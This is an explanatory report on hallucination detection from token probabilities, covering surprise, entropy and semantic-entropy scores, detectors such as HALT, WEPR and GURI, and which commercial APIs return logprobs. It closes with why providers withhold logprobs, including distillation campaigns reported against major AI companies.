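# Token Probabilities in Hallucination Checks: Using Open-Weight Models When an API Withholds Them

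## How token probabilities are turned into a hallucination score

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that the source document in its prompt does not support. False sentences are usually as fluent as true ones, so a reader who doesn't know the facts can't easily tell them apart. Some automatic checks use the probability of each word the model chose, which the model computes anyway as it writes, and treat a low probability as a warning. The main obstacle is that many companies that offer models over the internet return the text without the probabilities. Practitioners then run the finished answer, or the original question, through a second model on their own machines and use that model's probabilities instead.

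Three questions are easily confused: whether the model that wrote the answer was uncertain, whether another model gives the answer a low probability, and whether the answer is true. A model can split its probability between two dates and still produce the right one, or make a confident error by putting nearly all its probability on a wrong date. Token probabilities measure uncertainty directly, but how well they predict whether an answer is true has to be tested, and the results vary a good deal by task.

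### Tokens, logprobs and entropy

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can have more than 100,000 entries. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At low temperatures, the software nearly always draws the most likely token.

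The logprob of a token in the text is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, given all the text before it. The negative of the logprob is the token's surprise, which is close to zero when the model gave the token nearly all the probability and large when the token was unlikely. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is across all possible tokens at that position. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when every token is equally likely.

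How much of this users can see depends on how they access the model. A provider that offers a model through an application programming interface (API) runs it on its own servers. The customer sends a prompt and receives text, plus whatever else the provider decides to return. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model locally, and read every probability and internal activation.

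*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, sorts methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only text, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use hidden states and attention patterns, the intermediate numbers inside the model. These labels are not standard. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) calls token-probability scores "white-box".

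### Why a low probability might mean a false statement

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain the idea in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the distribution flattens because no particular John Smith stands out in the training text. Many professions are then about equally likely, and the model will probably sample a wrong one.

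Token probabilities should reveal some errors better than others. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. This kind of error should show up in the token probabilities, but a popular misconception learned from the training data may not, because the model repeats it on every run.

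### Four scores and one doubtful date

Suppose an answer has n tokens, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. The common scores are then:

- Mean surprise: −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)
- Maximum surprise: the largest of −ln p₁, −ln p₂, …, −ln pₙ
- Mean entropy: (1/n) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ), where Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(v) ln pᵢ(v) and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary
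- Length-normalised sequence probability: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The last of these takes the nth root because the plain product shrinks with every added token, so a long correct answer could score worse than a short wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues use the same normalisation and acknowledge that it has had some empirical success but has little theoretical basis. The result equals e^(−mean surprise), and perplexity, another common score, equals e^(mean surprise), so all three measures rank any set of answers in the same order from least to most surprising.

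If the answer "The bridge opened in 1932" is treated as five tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.30, their surprises are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.03 and 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The mean is 0.28 and the maximum is 1.20. The length-normalised probability is 0.75, which suggests a fairly confident answer and is the same figure that five tokens at 0.75 each would give. But the date is the only token that could make the sentence false, and the model gave it a probability of just 0.30. Averaging hides this more in longer sentences. If the same five tokens were part of a twenty-token sentence whose other fifteen tokens had a probability of 0.97 each, the mean surprise would fall to 0.09 while the maximum stayed at 1.20.

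An unusual verb can raise maximum surprise as much as a doubtful date can, and a longer answer is more likely to contain a harmless but unusual word.

Both surprise scores ignore the tokens that the model did not choose. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chosen token that has a probability of 0.5. In one case, a single other token has the remaining 0.5; in the other, fifty tokens have 0.01 each. Surprise is 0.69 nats in both cases, but entropy is 0.69 nats in the first and 2.65 in the second. A low probability is also ambiguous. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be the most likely candidate in a very flat distribution, or an unlikely token that was sampled by chance when another had a much higher probability.

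### Measuring whether a score works

Researchers mostly evaluate these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 1.2 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

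The main alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. If a set contains sixteen wrong answers and a detector flags ten answers, eight of them wrong, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. A detector that scores answers at random gets an area equal to the error rate in the data, so the baseline varies between datasets. For the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues annotated, the baseline was 0.73, so an area that looks high may be little better than chance.

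A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right. Calibration is separate from AUROC, since halving every confidence would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. Users who want to block answers below a fixed threshold therefore need to choose that threshold using graded examples from their own task.

The simple scores do moderately well on these measures. Bouchard and Chauhan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and compared the minimum token probability (the counterpart of maximum surprise) with the length-normalised probability. The minimum did better on the two multiple-choice sets and the two sets of open factual questions, while the length-normalised probability did better on the two arithmetic sets. This fits the bridge example, since whether a short factual answer is correct often depends on one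 token. Such scores can also be used to filter answers. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, keeping only answers with a confidence above 0.6 raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85.

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open-weight models. Every detector scored the same generated answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether those answers were correct. Perplexity reached an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.76 on question answering, depending on the model, but only 0.54 to 0.64 on news summaries. The lower scores are expected because a summary can take many acceptable forms, and most of its unlikely tokens are choices of phrasing.

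More access to the model did not guarantee better detection. On Llama 3.2 3B, black-box, gray-box and white-box detectors had nearly the same average scores (0.661, 0.665 and 0.659). The best white-box detectors outperformed every probability score on question answering (0.82 against 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B), but weaker ones lowered the white-box average.

### When the wording varies and the fact does not

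Uncertainty about wording can affect all of these scores, even when the model has little uncertainty about the fact. When asked for the capital of France, a model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". The token probabilities would then suggest uncertainty about the answer, although all three answers are correct and mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, answers this by measuring the spread over meanings. The procedure has three steps:

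1. Sample several answers to the same question (they used ten, at temperature 1) and record their token probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy: SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where c runs over the groups.

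A discrete variant uses the fraction of samples in each group instead of token probabilities, so it works with models that return only text. In the bridge example, suppose ten sampled answers all give 1932 but each is worded differently. Entropy over the exact strings would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while semantic entropy would be zero. If six answers mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1936, semantic entropy is 0.90 nats.

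Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model. Entropy over the exact wordings, with no grouping, averaged 0.691. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.687, and P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked to check an answer, scored 0.698. The discrete variant of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full version.

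The method's weak point is how it groups answers by meaning. A Llama 2 model was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The procedure counted these as different meanings, which added uncertainty where there was arguably none. Semantic entropy is also limited because its formula gives one score per question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question receive the same score.

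In the later benchmark by Li and colleagues, plain perplexity beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models, by 0.76 to 0.63 on Llama 3.1 8B. Two differences from the earlier study probably matter: the benchmark drew five samples per question instead of ten, and several of its question sets call for an option letter or a short extract, where there is little variation in wording to remove. Semantic entropy seems worth the extra computation for free-form, sentence-length answers, but its advantage is much less clear elsewhere.

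Computing semantic entropy takes several generations per question, plus the comparisons between them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains a small classifier to estimate it from the hidden states of a single answer. API customers can't use this method because the hidden states stay on the provider's servers.

### What the top few candidates reveal

APIs that return token probabilities usually give them for only the 20 or fewer most likely tokens at each position. Surprise is calculated from the chosen token's logprob alone, so this limit doesn't affect it. Exact entropy requires probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so a short list can only approximate it.

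In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) estimate entropy by summing −p log₂ p over the k listed candidates, and they calculate how much entropy this can miss. (Despite the title, the method needs logprobs.) If M unlisted tokens have a total probability of Q, the missing entropy is greatest when they share Q equally, so it is at most Q × (log₂ M − log₂ Q) bits. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1, the median Q at k = 10 was below 0.0001. The experiment sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens, so M was 40 and the bound comes to about 0.002 bits, which is negligible.

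The median makes the estimate look somewhat better than it is. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) found that the top ten candidates held 93% to 99% of the probability across 12 models. If 5% of the probability lies outside the list and could fall anywhere in a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the same bound exceeds one bit. The two measurements are compatible if the model is nearly certain at most positions and spreads its probability over many tokens at a minority of them. Those uncertain positions carry the strongest signal of hallucination, and a short list leaves out the most probability there.

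The loss looks tolerable in practice. HALT trains a small recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence step by step) on an answer's top-k logprobs, treating them as a time series. Its macro-F1 was 0.593 with one logprob per position, 0.635 with five, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with twenty. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall separately for right and wrong answers, then averages the two results.

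HALT is also relevant to the averaging problem in the bridge example. Classifiers given only summary statistics of each answer scored at most 0.430, well below every model given the sequence. Some of that gap may come from the metric. Shapiro and colleagues applied one threshold to ten very different kinds of task, which disadvantages any score whose typical level shifts between tasks. HALT itself reached a moderate AUROC of 0.72. It also performs worse on logprobs from a model it wasn't trained on. A detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.670 to 0.540 on logprobs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

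### A detector that learns from entropy contributions

Moslonka and colleagues average the estimated entropy over all positions in an answer and call the result the entropy production rate (EPR), which needs no training. Their second detector, the weighted version (WEPR), treats each candidate rank separately. At each position, the candidate of rank k contributes −p log₂ p, where p is its probability. For each rank, WEPR takes the average contribution over the answer and also the largest, so that one uncertain token can still flag the answer when the model is confident about the rest. A logistic regression learns a weight for each of these quantities from answers labelled right or wrong. With 15 ranks, it has 30 weights and a constant, few enough to fit on hundreds or thousands of examples.

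The experiments used four open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. The training data came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A fifth model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 95.7% of 1,333 cases.

With 15 candidates per position, AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.746 to 0.814 for EPR and from 0.820 to 0.858 for WEPR, depending on the model. SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues' method of comparing an answer with further samples, reached 0.701 to 0.811 with ten samples. It took at least ten seconds per answer, compared with roughly 80 microseconds for WEPR. HalluDetect, an earlier single-pass detector, scored close to WEPR on every model and slightly higher on one. For several models, the gains from adding candidates levelled off at eight to ten, so a short list from an API should be enough.

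WEPR performed worse on questions from a different source, scoring between 0.648 and 0.732 on WebQuestions without retraining. It scored higher (0.818 to 0.936) at detecting whether a model had the relevant page in its prompt when it answered a question about a company's annual report. However, that test used 50 questions about one report, and it measures whether evidence was missing more than whether the answer was false.

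The detector also raises false alarms when a model spreads probability across several styles or sentence structures, especially near the start of an answer, and it misses errors whose tokens the model gave high probability. Moslonka and colleagues did not test long reasoning or the largest commercial models.

### Adding the identity of the candidates

Detectors that use only the token probabilities of a single answer, such as HALT and WEPR, ignore the words themselves. They can't distinguish an even split between "big" and "small", which are incompatible answers, from an even split between "big" and "huge", which are synonyms, because the probabilities are identical.

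*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents GURI, a detector that uses the text of candidate tokens as well as their probabilities. GURI splits each of the top ten candidates at every position into pieces with a fixed tokenizer, looks up a vector for each piece, and averages the vectors to get an identity code for the candidate. A small network combines this code with the candidate's logprob into one number. A transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, then processes the resulting sequence and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Because every candidate goes through the same tokenizer, the detector can handle models with different vocabularies.

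The baseline is LOS-Net, a detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on token probabilities and ranks alone. It is a strong baseline. In its original tests, with up to 1,000 candidate tokens per position, it scored 0.72 to 0.95, while simple means, minima and maxima of the token probabilities scored 0.48 to 0.73.

Goldshtein and colleagues tested both detectors with ten candidates on three question sets: HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts), TriviaQA, and Natural Questions (with the relevant passage in the prompt). On three open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B), GURI raised mean AUROC from 0.721 to 0.791. It scored higher than the other detector in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.12. On GPT-4.1, which OpenAI serves only through its API, GURI raised the mean from 0.674 to 0.718. AUROC on that model rose for HotpotQA and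 Natural Questions but fell by 0.007 for TriviaQA.

The GPT-4.1 result deserves more weight than its size suggests, because those runs used only what the API returned. The open-weight runs gave the detector logprobs standardised with the mean and spread across the full vocabulary, which an API customer does not have.

The labels are a weakness in both settings. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference string, so a wrong answer that mentioned the right name in passing would count as correct, and a sensible refusal counted as a hallucination. The open-weight models also had to generate 100 tokens even if they finished answering sooner, and a match in the extra text counted too.

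The "big" and "huge" example makes what GURI learns from the words seem clearer than it is. The identity codes are random vectors, so words with similar meanings don't get similar codes unless they happen to share a piece. Replacing these codes with vectors from a trained language model, which do encode similarity of meaning, made results slightly worse in all nine cases. The whole gain came from the identities of the candidates that the model did not choose. The detector may be learning which alternatives tend to accompany errors, perhaps including the opening words of a refusal, without comparing meanings at all.

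GURI also beat LOS-Net in 17 of 18 tests where the detectors were trained on one open-weight model and tested on another model's answers to the same question set. When training and testing used different question sets, one of which was Natural Questions, GURI's score fell to about 0.53, close to guessing and no better than LOS-Net's.

### What each score requires

Most of the scores above use probabilities that a model reports for text it has just written. In teacher-forced scoring, a model instead assigns probabilities to text that already exists, such as another model's answer. Shapiro and colleagues collected answers from many sources, ran each one through Llama in a single pass, and recorded the probability of every token without generating any text. The software has to return the logprob of each given token whatever its rank, because a top-k list may leave out tokens that the scoring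 model ranks low. In the HALT data, about 2% of tokens fell outside the top 19.

| Score | What the model must supply |
|---|---|
| Mean surprise, maximum surprise, length-normalised probability | The chosen token's logprob at each position |
| Mean entropy, exact | The full distribution at each position |
| Mean entropy, estimated; the EPR and WEPR detectors | Top-k logprobs, with k of about ten |
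| GURI | The chosen token's logprob and the top-k logprobs, with the text of each token |
| Semantic entropy | The chosen tokens' logprobs for several sampled answers |
| Semantic entropy, discrete variant | The text of several sampled answers |
| Any surprise or entropy score for an answer that a different model wrote | The ability to score a given text, plus the logprobs or distributions that the score normally uses |

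## Which token probabilities the major APIs return

As of early December 2026, customers can't get token probabilities (logprobs) from most of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI doesn't return them for its newest model family, GPT-6.2, Google has stopped returning them for Gemini 3, and Anthropic's API has no option for them. Some cheaper and older models still return them, as do some companies that host open-weight models. One reason to withhold them is that they can reveal details of a model's design.

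### What an API can include or leave out

An API that "supports logprobs" may return only some of the following, and each omission rules out different checks:

- The chosen token's logprob. Every surprise score depends on it, as does the full version of semantic entropy.
- The top-k logprobs. Estimated entropy needs these, and so do the HALT, WEPR and GURI detectors. P(True) usually needs them too, because "True" may not be the token that the model chose.
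- The full distribution. Only exact entropy requires it, so its absence costs a hallucination check fairly little.
- Logprobs for text that the customer supplies. Without them, a customer can't use the generator for teacher-forced scoring, for example to compare the probability of its own answer with that of a corrected one.
- Logprobs for hidden reasoning. Without them, a customer can't see uncertainty that the model resolved before it began the visible answer.

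*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model supported a fixed action, such as sending an email to a particular address. With open-weight models, the researchers supplied the action's text and added up the log-odds of its tokens. Customers can't score supplied text with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so the researchers used a forced-choice question for those models. It separated high-scoring from low-scoring cases only on GPT-4o mini.

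Even when an API returns logprobs for the final answer, they may show almost none of the uncertainty in the model's hidden reasoning. If that reasoning alternates between 1930 and 1932 before settling on 1930, the model may then copy that date into the answer with a probability close to 1.

### OpenAI

GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to customers in 2020, returned logprobs for up to five candidate tokens per position. It could also echo the customer's prompt with a logprob for each token. The model behind ChatGPT returned no logprobs when it reached the API in March 2023. OpenAI added them to its chat models late that year, and later chat models returned up to 20 candidates. Chat models did not keep the echo option. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed davinci-002 and babbage-002, the successors to the GPT-3 base models, for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

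Reasoning models write out hidden working before they answer. Customers in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that no reasoning model had returned logprobs since o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. One customer had used logprobs to judge confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and had to drop the check after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

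GPT-5.1 and several later models let customers switch reasoning off, and customers report that the API again returned logprobs in that mode, though unreliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread that runs past the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, one customer got up to five candidate tokens per position from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob, but requests for two or more candidates caused a server error. Another customer later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

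A customer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, found that GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs for a plain reply but an empty logprobs field with structured output, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with structured output. This matters because developers often use structured output to extract a single label or date, where one token's probability would be most informative.

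GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026 without logprobs or custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the wider GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these models should still return logprobs in that mode. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the settings for both. The versions of the two guides cited here date from 25 November 2026.

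Switching reasoning off doesn't recover the token probabilities behind a reasoned answer. The model may answer differently without reasoning, and the logprobs would then describe the new answer. A customer could compare the two answers as a check, but the new logprobs wouldn't measure the uncertainty of the process that produced the original.

Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on one API model, GPT-4.1, which avoids this problem because it doesn't reason before answering. In August 2026, OpenAI's shutdown list included the smaller GPT-4.1 nano but not GPT-4.1.

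### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's API returns text without logprobs. This is probably still true of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, since Anthropic has been removing related controls. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and the other sampling settings, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 doesn't support temperature either. Users of either model can still collect several answers and compare them, but they can't raise the temperature to get more variety.

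Google promoted logprobs before withdrawing them. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Customers could request the chosen token's logprob and between 1 and 20 alternatives. Dong, who works in developer relations at Google, recommended judging how well retrieved documents supported an answer by averaging its logprobs, which gives mean surprise with the sign reversed.

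Pydantic, which makes a software library for building AI agents, lists Gemini logprobs as available only through Vertex AI and only for responses that aren't streamed. In the undated thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers reported that logprobs requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that used to work had suddenly started returning a "not supported" error. One said that logprobs had stopped working for Gemini 2.5 too.

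By August 2026, a reply on Google's developer forum had confirmed that Gemini 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. A customer called J_Kvt had asked whether it was a bug, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4, so a customer should send that model a test request before building a check on it.

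Google's newer Interactions API has no logprobs field. LossFunctionary asked about the omission in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* and was told that Google had simplified the interface to return only the model's top output. That explains why the API omits alternative answers better than it explains why the API omits the chosen token's logprob.

xAI was more open in 2025. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that every xAI model available through OpenRouter returned logprobs, with eight candidates per position. They also tracked Grok 4's logprobs from July to October 2025. Whether xAI's newer models do the same is unconfirmed.

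### Hosts of open-weight models

Companies that host open-weight models often return only text, even though the models' parameters are public. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request, including endpoints for Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned five candidate tokens, xAI eight, and the other hosts 20. A limit of five is a slight handicap for HALT and WEPR, which work better with about ten.

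Customers who run the model themselves have more control over which probabilities they get, but the serving software can still limit them. According to a post in *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread about Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference (TGI), the server returns logprobs for generated tokens on request. It returns them for prompt tokens only if the operator enabled that option at launch, and it doesn't normally return the full distribution. A program that loads the model directly can read all of these.

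The table gives the position for each provider. None of the closed models listed offers the full distribution or logprobs for hidden reasoning.

| Model and access | Chosen token's logprob | Top-k logprobs | Logprobs for supplied text | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No | November 2026 |
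| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | With reasoning off; the API's general limit is 20 | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Yes | Up to 20 | No | 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Indirect, 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Google Gemini 3.X | No | No | No | August 2026, forum reply |
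| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Yes | Up to 20 | No | July 2025; customer report by August 2026 |
| xAI models on OpenRouter | Yes | 8 | No | 2025 |
| Open-weight models on commercial hosts | Some hosts | Usually 5 or 20 | Varies by host | 2025 |
| Open-weight models on the customer's own TGI server | Yes | Yes | If enabled at launch | Undated forum post |

### Why the returned numbers are imperfect

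APIs report logprobs to several decimal places, but identical requests can return different values. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the logprobs for the first token of the reply. Each candidate token's logprob fluctuated around its average.

This variation can arise because servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips or software. Random sampling can't explain the variation, because the model computes the logprobs before the software draws a token. The same answer could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next if its score is close to the threshold. Averaging over many tokens should reduce some of the variation, but this doesn't help maximum surprise, which depends on a single token.

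The short list of candidates also omits part of the distribution. In Dong's example, Gemini classifies a lukewarm restaurant review as "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, while "Positive" and "Negative" have logprobs of −4.8219 and −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves about 0.01 for all other tokens. The customer can't see how that remainder is spread, so they can only estimate the entropy.

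The reported values may also differ from the ones used for sampling. One customer in the GPT-5 mini thread claims that OpenAI calculates them separately, hides special tokens (the markers that structure a conversation), and masks the logprob of any sampled token ranked below the top 20, but this is the customer's inference. If it is right, the API withholds the logprobs of the tokens that are most important for a hallucination check to flag.

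### Detecting a changed model from one token

The fluctuations are small enough on average that logprobs can reveal when a provider has changed a model. Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. It compares an API at two different times:

1. Send the same one-letter prompt ten times in each period, request one token of output, and record the top-k logprobs.
2. Average each candidate's logprob over the ten responses from each period. If a candidate is missing from a response, use the lowest logprob listed there.
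3. Compute S = (1/n) × (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|), where aᵢ and bᵢ are candidate i's averages in the two periods and n is the number of candidates.
4. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten, recompute S, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original.

For example, if three candidates' averages differ by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, S is 0.15. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least that high, the p-value is 0.002, and ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain it.

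To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further, removed some weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They also mixed the test prompts with real user prompts in each batch to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

Logprob tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, which here means the chance that S is higher when comparing an altered model with the original than when comparing the original with itself. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing the accuracy scored 0.878, and comparing samples of generated text scored 0.670. The confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain, but logprob tracking is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests for a year would cost $0.14 with logprob tracking,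 $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text samples.

The method was also much more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 removed and the text samples needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples). All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

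Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no record of what the providers had done, so they set a high threshold for flagging a change and probably missed smaller ones. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

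An unannounced change can undermine a hallucination check that used to work. Detectors such as HALT and WEPR are trained on the logprobs of particular models, and even a simple surprise threshold depends on how a model usually distributes probability. Customers could run the one-token test routinely and recheck their thresholds against graded answers whenever it detects a change. However, the test can't be used on GPT-6.2 or Gemini 3, which no longer return the logprobs it needs. Providers can also restrict such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

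## Why providers withhold token probabilities

Providers have said little about why they withhold logprobs. Google told a customer that it left them out of the Interactions API to simplify the API. It also confirmed that it deliberately omits them from Gemini 3.X, but didn't explain why. OpenAI's guides cover when developers should remove the logprob settings, but OpenAI doesn't say why there. None of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to have publicly given distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a reason for withholding logprobs.

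Outsiders infer that providers withhold logprobs to hinder distillation, because all three companies complain about distillation and logprobs would make it more efficient. There is firmer evidence for a second motive, which is to keep details of the model secret. Logprobs can reveal such details, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after researchers demonstrated this in 2024. Other explanations, such as hidden reasoning and the cost of supporting another feature, are mostly guesswork.

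### What a distribution teaches a student model

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one model to generate outputs that can be used to train another. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. A student trained on the teacher's full probability distributions learns how likely every token was at each position, not just which one was sampled.

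Suppose a teacher model can continue "The cat drank the" with one of three words, and the word sampled is "milk". An untrained student model assigns equal probability to all three. Standard training pushes each word's score up or down in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. With only the text, the target is 1 for "milk" and 0 for the other two words. With the full distribution, each word's target is the probability the teacher gave it.

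| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the text | Push from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| water | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| tea | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.23 |

Training on the text pushes "water" and "tea" down equally, although the teacher gives "water" three times the probability of "tea". If the student trained on many of the teacher's completions of the same sentence, the pushes would average out to those in the last column. But "tea" would turn up only about once in ten completions, and most sentences in a training set appear once. The student can therefore learn the same thing from far fewer examples if it trains on the full distribution.

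A list of 20 candidates would reveal most of the teacher's probability distribution, since the 20 most likely tokens usually hold nearly all the probability. The chosen token's logprob reveals much less. It would show that "milk" had a probability of 0.6, but not how the remaining 0.4 was divided among the other words. Logprobs are also harder to use if the student splits text into different tokens than the teacher does, because their candidates then don't line up.

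According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, companies that distil their own models can use the teacher model's probability distribution or hidden states, whereas unauthorised copiers often have only its outputs. The brief doesn't mention API logprobs or estimate how much faster a copier would learn with them.

### What the copying campaigns collected

The largest distillation campaigns that providers have described took place without logprobs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. The campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. The post doesn't mention logprobs, and Claude's API didn't return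 them.

Google made a similar complaint that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a single campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 requests.

Later accounts focus on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which providers usually hide or summarise. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 30 September 2026) describes an effort, begun in early July, to extract this protected reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence.

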